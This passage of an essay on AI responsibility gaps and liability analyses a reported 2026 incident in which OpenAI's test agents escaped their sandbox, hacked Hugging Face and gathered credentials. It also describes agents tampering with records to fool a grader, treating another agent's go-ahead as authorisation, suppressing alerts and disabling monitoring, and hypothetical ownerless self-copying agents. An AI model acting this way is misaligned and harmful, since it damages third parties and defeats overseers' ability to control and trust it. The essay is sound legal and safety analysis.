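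The result does not carry over directly to AI systems that act in loops. The model also treats a machine as an agent like any other, so the agent it identifies might be a machine. But the idea of being responsible for a gap is useful because it applies naturally to people who decide to build a machine that nobody will be able to answer for.

### When the machine is more intelligent than its makers

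Matthias's first premise, that responsibility requires control, is about people and is the same for any machine. It does not specify when a person must have had control. A driver who passes out drunk has no control when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, the makers of a superintelligence might lose all control over what it does but still have controlled the decision to build it.

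The premise that makers cannot predict what a machine will do is stronger in one respect when the machine is more intelligent than humans, because they may be unable to understand its methods even afterwards. If AI systems designed it, no person made the choices that a maker normally makes, and the last human designers may be several generations of machines away. That distance gives those designers a better excuse for any particular fault, but it does not excuse whoever decided to let machines design their successors without checking the results.

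In another respect, greater intelligence weakens the premise. I cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program, but I can predict that it will beat me. People who knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve could foresee roughly what the outcome would be without knowing how it would get there. Makers who did not know its goals could still foresee that they were building something they might be unable to stop. The makers of the learning lift also faced uncertainty, but they knew the worst likely result was a long wait for its passengers.

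The operators have the best excuse. A technician who runs a power grid with a machine her employer bought did not design the machine, cannot understand it and may have had no say in the purchase. If it cuts off a town's power for reasons she could not have known, blaming her would be unfair in the same way Sparrow feared blaming officers would be. The people who chose the machine are better candidates for blame, provided they knew, or should have known, how little control she would have.

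The remaining premise is that nobody else had control. The machine presumably did, in some sense, and one that understood moral reasons better than we do might be harder to excuse than the autonomous weapons Sparrow discusses. Whether it could be responsible depends on what responsibility requires of a mind.

If the machine is not responsible, the main question is whether its makers are to blame for knowingly building something whose behaviour they could not foresee. Danaher thinks it would be wrong to call this reckless in every case, because we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way and it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected.

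Unpredictability alone is not enough to make a machine's builders blameworthy. Parents create beings whose choices they cannot foresee, and nobody blames them for that. But a child grows up slowly among people who can teach it and, if necessary, restrain it, and even a very bad person can usually do only limited harm. A machine that nobody can restrain has neither of these safeguards. Building one exposes everyone to a risk with no clear upper limit, and most people never agreed to it.

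So I think building such a machine would be blameworthy unless its makers had very strong reasons and had done what they could to limit the danger. They would deserve blame for imposing the risk, even if nothing went wrong. If their reasons were strong enough and the machine caused a disaster anyway, there would still be a responsibility gap. Matthias's conclusion would then hold, but in far fewer cases than he supposed.

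Makers who say that a rival would have built the machine anyway have at most a partial excuse. Jiang and Naumov's test would excuse them completely, since no laboratory acting alone could have guaranteed that the machine would not exist. The test seems too lenient, because we would still blame a factory for poisoning a river even if its neighbour was about to do the same.

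## Who answers in law: the OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

Liability does not require blame, so the law might hold someone liable even when no one is morally responsible. The best test of this so far is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### What the agents did

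OpenAI tested how well its new models could attack software so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI relaxed the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Most ran on an unreleased research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol.

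METR later counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day.

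The agents were persistent because many of the tasks were extremely hard. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

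OpenAI published parts of the agents' written reasoning about what to do. One agent noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but arguably served the goal. Another held back until a different agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part and called the activity unethical.

### Criminal law and the missing intent

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that legislators wrote this language for humans. If a person had written that an attack was probably out of bounds and then continued, a prosecutor would use the note as evidence of guilt. But nobody can prosecute an AI agent, and no evidence has emerged that anyone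 at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

A prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone at the company personally had a guilty state of mind. Ryan Calo, another law professor, thinks a criminal case would probably fail. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he said a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning "substantially certain the crime would occur" and willing to go ahead anyway. This is a stricter test than the usual one in criminal law, where recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The difference could matter because OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings before the attack.

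British law poses a similar problem. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend access and to know that it is unauthorised. A second offence covers recklessness and extends to "causing an act to be done", but according to the commentary it probably does not cover someone who sets an agent running. The recklessness concerns the damage that a deliberate act might cause, and here no human knew about the act.

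Some early comments stressed that the agents meant no harm. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Meaning no harm would not excuse a human hacker, since entering a system without permission is an offence even if the intruder damages nothing.

### Why the employer's route is closed

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. Weil argues that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would clearly have been liable.

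The same rule does not cover an AI agent. It makes an employer liable only when an employee has done something legally wrong, and an AI system is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach. According to Mondaq's commentary, the question is untested in Britain, so a court there could still extend the rule.

Weil also considers what would happen if the law did give AI systems such duties. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks OpenAI would be liable for the agents, as the nightclub is for the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, a good score, though by forbidden means.

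Evidence published since Weil wrote makes the comparison harder to apply. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task, so it is unclear whether it was still doing the job it was given. The rule would also have an odd effect, because a company would pay when its agents pursued their task too eagerly but might not if they had developed aims of their own, which is the more dangerous failure.

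### Negligence, and who holds the evidence

Without vicarious liability, a victim has to show that OpenAI itself was negligent, meaning that it had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused the loss as a result. Writing in July, Weil thought this might be quite difficult. Relaxing the safeguards was not clearly unreasonable, since it is useful to know what a model can do without them, and OpenAI had also tried to isolate the agents and train them to follow rules against such conduct.

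The case against OpenAI now looks stronger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues' *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) used the company's own disclosures to trace a series of warnings.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Let the work continue |
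| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the message board | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert shows that agents have taken over an internal service | Repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

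The attack on Hugging Face happened between the last two warnings. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

OpenAI also admits that it did not run its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning on this test, although it already did so for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It found that the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack other systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

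Courts often ask whether a precaution was available and affordable. A company will struggle to argue that a precaution was too much to expect if it was already taking it elsewhere. OpenAI can reply that the estimate about monitoring was made after the event, when it knew what to look for, and that using ChatGPT's full protections would have defeated the purpose of a test meant to measure what the models could do without them. The second reply does not apply to monitoring, which could have run without making the agents less capable.

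The company says the people who handled the 5 July alert did not know how much the agents had been communicating. This is a weak defence, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. The type of loss might be a bigger obstacle for a victim, because American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for financial harm, such as the cost of cleaning up after a break-in, if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

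OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence about the care it took. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry by three researchers who spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They focused on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the inquiry did not assess how effective the safeguards were, which is what a court would most want to know. A claimant could demand documents, but only after starting a lawsuit.

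Hugging Face hasn't filed a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that there ought to be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes like this, but that his company would not take legal action for now. So no court has yet had to decide what reasonable care means when testing a powerful AI agent. Calo expects later victims to have an easier time in court, because companies can no longer say that nobody foresaw such an incident.

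### AB 316 and the cases now in court

The first lawsuit came from an organisation the agents had not attacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law and claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It asks the court to forbid OpenAI, including its agents, to access other people's computers without authorisation, and does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

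LASST's complaint relies partly on AB 316, a 2025 California law. Under it, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still raise other defences, including that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California. Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents acted autonomously. It could still argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have expected what happened, and Hugging Face would have to prove otherwise. The law therefore prevents a company from using a responsibility gap as an excuse, but it does not establish fault.

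It also cannot supply a missing state of mind. LASST alleges under the anti-hacking law that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST also accuses employees or officers of causing this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. The warnings from May to July might support that second accusation, but staff who misjudged an alert were not necessarily avoiding the truth.

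California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken a different approach. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation and a subpoena announced at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said the company "misled and endangered the public" (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's law on unfair business practices, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community, because the danger outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

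Both claims concern the company's conduct, so the state does not have to show what any agent knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate attacks.

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalties would be only $1.75 million for each of the two OpenAI companies the state is suing, so the court order and the claim on profits are the more serious threats.

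OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about how the state chose whom to sue, but it would be a poor defence to a charge of carelessness, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

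Many other authorities are looking into the incident. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced on 24 August that it had issued a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Montana and a US Senate subcommittee also opened inquiries. In September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

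The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands of more than 50 pages each in October, then required Anthropic executives to testify. By early November it had not taken legal action against either company. No court had ruled on California's claims when the state filed them.

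### Liability without fault

Weil's solution is to apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to the development of the most advanced AI. Strict liability already covers some activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper has to pay, however good the fence was.

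The rule would remove the hardest parts of a negligence claim. Nobody would have to define reasonable care for a technology that its developers cannot fully check, and victims would not need OpenAI's internal records to prove that it fell short. Companies would also have a reason to look for the cheapest ways to reduce risk, including during internal testing, which most AI regulation does not cover because it applies only once a company releases a product.

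One objection to strict liability is that it ignores whether a company could have done better. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times, notes that some people would rather ask whether the developer was negligent or the incident was an unavoidable accident. Strict liability might also discourage safety testing, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test meant to inform safeguards. However, companies would be liable for harm, not for testing itself, so a well-contained test would add no liability.

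The comparison with tigers is also imperfect. People know what a tiger is likely to do, and few keep one. More than a billion people use AI, mostly without danger, and courts have usually reserved this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities. Weil's proposal avoids much of this difficulty because only a few companies develop the most advanced models, though courts would still have to decide which models qualify as the most advanced.

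The incident is a weaker example of the need for strict liability than it first appeared. Weil argued in July that OpenAI's precautions failed even though they were not obviously careless, which is the kind of case strict liability is for. But if OpenAI ignored warnings for weeks, ordinary negligence might be enough. Strict liability would then matter mainly because it does not depend on a company publishing evidence against itself, as OpenAI did.

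Strict liability is also of little use if the harm is greater than the company can pay. Weil suggests compulsory insurance, but admits that some risks are too large to insure. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in cases like this one, in proportion to the disaster that the same conduct might have caused. This would be hard to achieve in the United States, where the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A cleanup that cost $1 million would support a total of perhaps $10 million, far less than the cost of a national blackout.

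Legislators could avoid some of these problems. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, unless a user or another company intended the conduct or was negligent. Developers would have to pay regardless of how much care they took.

### What European law adds

The European Union already has a version of liability without fault, under which anyone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Its new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether an AI system was defective will have to consider the effect of the system's ability to keep learning after release.

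The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and requires them to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

If an AI assistant deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim compensation under the directive without having to work out why it did so. Hugging Face could not use the directive because only individuals can claim and data used for work falls outside it. A maker is also not liable for a product it never put on the market, and OpenAI's research model was for internal use only.

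A maker can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could become important for AI, because makers often cannot explain their systems' behaviour.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by allowing courts to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. Negligence claims now depend on each country's national law.

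The EU's AI Act separately requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. According to Mondaq's commentary, the Commission could enforce this duty only from 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in. Reporting would give victims and regulators some of the evidence needed for a lawsuit, but it would not compensate anyone.

### The argument over the word "rogue"

OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Nguyen and colleagues think such language protects the company. In their view, a model's outputs result from human decisions, and OpenAI's managers set the goals, loosened the rules and chose to resume testing. They call the incident a series of ordinary safety failures and see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. Investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved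 may help the company defend itself.

Officials from both parties have made similar points. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems", and his complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies must answer for their systems and that records showed the systems had followed instructions.

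Ferguson's description is only half right here. The agents pursued the goal they had been given, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and at least one noted that its instructions did not cover the attack. Like the drunk driver in the previous section, OpenAI could still be responsible for its earlier choices, even if nobody directed the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues seem right that "rogue" should not work as an excuse, and AB 316 puts the same view into law. But anyone who followed their advice to look at management instead of the model would miss some of the best evidence against management. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had then rewarded this behaviour. Nobody could ask whether the company should have noticed without first studying the model.

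The opposite worry is that a future agent might have no company behind it. For five days in July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. Weil lists what then went right for the victim: OpenAI identified itself, described its decisions in writing and had enough money to pay. If an agent ran on rented computers with no known operator, its victim would have nobody to sue, and none of the rules above would help, because each requires a defendant.

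### If the agents had far exceeded their makers

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from records that the agents left behind. OpenAI could read their reasoning and messages to work out what had happened. A much more capable system might leave misleading records, or none. California's complaint already cites an OpenAI report from October that some of its internal agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened on a larger scale, a negligence claim could fail for lack of proof even if the company had been careless. Rules that presume fault when evidence is missing, or that don't require fault, would then become much more important.

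Foreseeing the specific harm would also be harder. OpenAI might have predicted an attack on a site that was likely to hold the answers to its test, but the makers of a far more intelligent system could foresee only a general danger. A court would then have to ask whether it was reasonable to run the system at all. In the July case, OpenAI could have taken precautions such as better monitoring and a quicker response to alerts. If no precaution would have been enough for the more intelligent system, its makers could not defend themselves by saying they took every reasonable care, because reasonable care would have meant not running it.

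Legal remedies would be weakened most. Damages work only if someone can measure the loss and pay for it, and a court order works only if the company can obey it. After OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it took nine days to find the last copy of the research model, which was not trying to hide. If LASST won its order against a company that could not control its agents, the company could comply only by switching them off, and the order would be useless if it could no longer do that.

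## Whether a machine can itself be held to account

When a company has lost control of its agent, or no company runs it, only the machine itself is left to hold to account. To be held to account, it would need to understand reasons, truthfully report what it did, and have something to lose.

### Understanding reasons

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for holding anything responsible. It must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on that judgement. It must also have the information to make that judgement and control which option it takes. A hurricane meets none of the conditions. A dog pursues goals and has some control, but cannot judge right and wrong. List treats "conversability", a term from Philip Pettit, as a practical sign of the ability to judge right and wrong. When given reasons against its acts, a conversable agent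 can defend them with reasons or change them.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had enough information and control, since a few of them refused to take part. It is less clear whether they could judge right and wrong. The refusals on ethical grounds suggest that moral reasons can sometimes change what an agent does. But one agent treated a fellow agent's permission as enough, and nobody who understood why breaking into a stranger's computers is wrong would think a colleague's permission made it right.

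The legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *'Hard AI Crime'* that an agent built to maximise a fixed goal can respond to self-interested reasons but not to moral ones. Criminal law views infants and some people with mental disorders similarly, as able to act intentionally but not to weigh moral reasons. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further and calls AI agents psychopaths that can promise to reform but feel no guilt. These descriptions fit a program that only maximises trading profits, but they fit less well when some copies of a language model refuse on moral grounds.

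An experiment could help to settle this. Researchers could tell some copies of an agent that a computer's owner had agreed to let them in, and tell other copies that the owner had refused. If both groups broke in equally often, consent would make no difference to the agent, whatever it wrote about consent. If the copies told of a refusal broke in less often, that would be weaker evidence that consent did matter to the agent, because an agent that suspected a test might behave well only for the test.

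A superintelligence could probably explain why theft is wrong better than any philosopher. It might still steal, because knowing that an act is wrong may not motivate an agent that has no desire to do right, as Hume's followers argue against Kant's. It would then resemble a psychopath who knows the moral rules and is unmoved by them, and philosophers disagree about whether such a person deserves blame.

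### Giving a true account

A machine's stated reasons, like a person's, may have played no part in what it did. With people, courts deal with this by checking a witness's testimony against evidence the witness did not control.

List recommends a similar check for machines, the "ethical black box" that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store what a system sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident.

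A recorder is useful only if the machine cannot alter the record. Unlike an aircraft, an agent that expects a penalty has a reason to edit its own data. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records to fool the automated grader. The agents still left plenty of evidence, so current agents partly meet this condition, mostly because they are bad at hiding things.

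A superintelligence might hide things better, and even an honest one might give an account too long and complicated for anyone to follow. If it gave a shorter version, it would have to choose what to leave out, and people could not tell whether the missing part mattered.

### The comparison with companies

Companies suggest that something other than a human being can be responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it. Yet nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster, because the law looked for guilty individuals and the failure was largely the organisation's. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap. His argument then extends to machines:

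1. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals of their own.
2. Some companies can also judge right and wrong and act on the judgement, through procedures such as compliance departments and ethics committees.
3. Such a company can therefore be responsible for its acts, over and above the responsibility of its members.
4. None of this requires a body or a brain, so an AI system that met the same conditions could be responsible too.

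List thought in 2021 that the early AI systems came nowhere near meeting them. His argument also leaves people responsible for what they contribute. Someone who knowingly operates, authorises or designs a harmful system answers for that role, as a company's managers, directors and founders do. But List sees no guarantee that these shares will add up to the responsibility we would assign to a person who had done the same harm.

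The obvious objection is that a company contains people, and it may respond to moral reasons only because they do. List replies that what matters is whether the organisation responds, and that a different mechanism could produce the same ability in a machine. His reply seems right about understanding, but it does not deal with consequences. When a court fines a company, shareholders lose money and directors may lose their jobs, so the people inside have reasons to change how it behaves. List notes that people make up a company but only create an AI system, which may then run with little or no human input. A fine would hurt nobody inside such a system unless the machine itself cared about the money.

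*Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) concludes that AI agents differ from companies in ways that make companies the wrong model for AI responsibility. The comparison still seems useful because it separates the ability to follow moral reasons, which a machine might acquire, from exposure to loss, which a company has through its members.

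List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is a moral agent or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Engineers could try to build a moral agent by writing explicit rules into it, which makes it easier to check in advance, or by training it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may copy human judgement better but is harder to verify. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the demand for moral machines is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group that accepts it responsible.

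### Punishment and deterrence

Nerantzi and Sartor largely accept Sparrow's point that nobody can punish something that cannot suffer, but they think the law could still deter machines. They discuss "hard AI crime", in which a machine intentionally does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human involved has a guilty state of mind.

In their example, a company tells an AI trader to maximise profit. The trader discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, in order to mislead other traders. Suppose that spoofing earns 10 units and honest trading earns 2. There is a 20 percent chance of detection, which costs 2 units in lost reputation. The trader compares the averages:

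- Spoofing without a fine: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the trader spoofs.
- Spoofing with a fine of 100: 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, which is worse than the 2 units from honest trading, so the trader stays honest.

Economists have long proposed setting criminal penalties for people in this way. Critics reply that human offenders rarely make such calculations, and Hegel objected that punishing people only to deter others treats them like dogs threatened with a stick. Neither criticism applies to a machine that calculates by design and has no moral rights. Nerantzi and Sartor still want limits on fines, because a court may blame the wrong agent and because breaking a rule is occasionally justified, as in an emergency.

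In this example, however, the trader counts only its user's gains and losses. The user pays any fine, and the trader avoids fines because its designers built it to protect the user's money. Deterrence therefore depends on how people design the trader. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project finds that the only candidates for punishment are people who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly.

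It is also unclear whether current agents would respond as the trader does. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack cheated even though they expected the grader to check how they had found their answers, and some tried to conceal their cheating. A threat of punishment might teach an agent to avoid detection.

Copying weakens every kind of sanction. Krook points out that if a court punishes one running copy of a model, the user can open a new account and start another. If it punishes the model as a whole, it also shuts down millions of copies that did nothing wrong. A copied agent can also take on a new identity more easily than a human offender can. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares such an agent to a "phoenix company", which a dishonest owner sets up to continue the business of a failed company without its debts.

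Some sanctions work even if the machine does not care about them. Leibo and colleagues note that shutting down a faulty agent protects people, and that correcting it may keep it from repeating the fault. But we do the same with dangerous cars without holding them accountable. Nerantzi and Sartor show how the law might make some machines safer, but Sparrow's point about punishment still holds.

### Persons that shield their owners

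A court can take property from a legal person, so legal personality might give a machine something to lose. Having this status doesn't imply that the machine is conscious or has moral worth. List gives the example of a university, which can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it do its work, not because the university matters for its own sake.

In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered extending legal personality to AI, and asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". More than 150 experts signed an open letter of protest in 2018. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said that manufacturers merely wanted to escape responsibility for their machines. Parliament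 dropped the idea in a 2020 resolution, concluding that it was unnecessary to give AI legal personality.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the criticism in a 2017 article, arguing that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, while victims would struggle to hold the electronic persons to account. If a delivery firm registered each of its robots as a separate person with $10,000 in the bank, and one of them caused $1 million in damage, the victim could win the case and still collect only 1 percent of the loss.

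List replies that legal personality for machines need not excuse the humans involved, any more than a company's legal personality excuses its directors. That is true of people who did something wrong themselves. But one of the main reasons for setting up a company is to protect investors from its debts, so the worry that legal personality for machines could shield people from liability is realistic.

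Under Roman law, an owner could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, for doing business, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of that fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance before it can operate. Whether this protects victims depends almost entirely on the amount. If the required fund is smaller than the harm an agent can do, it can protect the owner from liability for the rest.

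### The case for limited rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue for legal rights on different grounds, to prevent war between humans and machines. They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

Suppose, for example, that each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A side that attacks therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1 each.

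Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Economic rights would allow a long series of small trades that benefit both sides. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 5 and a surprise attack only 4. A court could also take property from an AI system that owned some.

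Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, since in the example a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Trade also helps only if people have something the machine wants and cannot get more easily by force. That may be true for systems near the human level, but it is doubtful for a superintelligence that could do all human work itself and had other uses for the land and energy people use.

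### State laws against machine personality

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law against legal personality for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, its law clarifies that "person" in the state's statutes does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

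Other states have considered similar bills. The Oklahoma House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after the bill reached the Senate's calendar in April. A Missouri bill would bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies and declare them incapable of bearing fault (Didonna, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, 2026). In September, a Kentucky state representative proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

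The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said he wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI". That aim is sensible, but it can be achieved without banning legal personality for AI. California's AB 316 removes the excuse that an AI acted autonomously, and it does not have to settle what an AI is.

Several of the bills also declare that AI is not conscious. That is a separate question from legal personality, which companies have though nobody thinks they are conscious. The Regulatory Review's main criticism is that none of the laws expires or requires legislators to revisit the ban. It proposes a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew it. The limit would do little harm now, and a later legislature might want to give a narrow legal status to a kind of machine that does not yet exist.

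### The agent nobody owns

The best argument for giving machines a status that lets them be held to account concerns agents without owners. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute and campaigns on AI rights, describes an agent called Lucy that moves its funds to a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented such an agent, though Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one.

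Current proposals would not solve this problem. A US Senate bill of October 2026 would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems, but Lucy has no company. Ohio's proposed House Bill 469 would assign an AI system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, which helps only if a court can find that person. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would help with honest users, but not if the sponsor died or hid behind anonymous shell companies.

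Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage while their owners are far away or impossible to identify, so courts allow a victim to sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can sell the ship and pay the victim. By analogy, a court could hear a case against an ownerless agent, seize its funds and order its software shut down.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that can be taken apart. Lawmakers then don't have to choose between treating a machine as a full person and treating it as a thing. An ownerless agent might have a registered identity and a duty to pay for damage, but no vote. An AI that a community valued as a keeper of its history might have protection from deletion and few duties, much as New Zealand gave the Whanganui River a legal status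 in 2017 that reflects its importance to local Māori. But Leibo and colleagues assume that the makers of the underlying models are already accountable for them, and the lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that this is far from settled.

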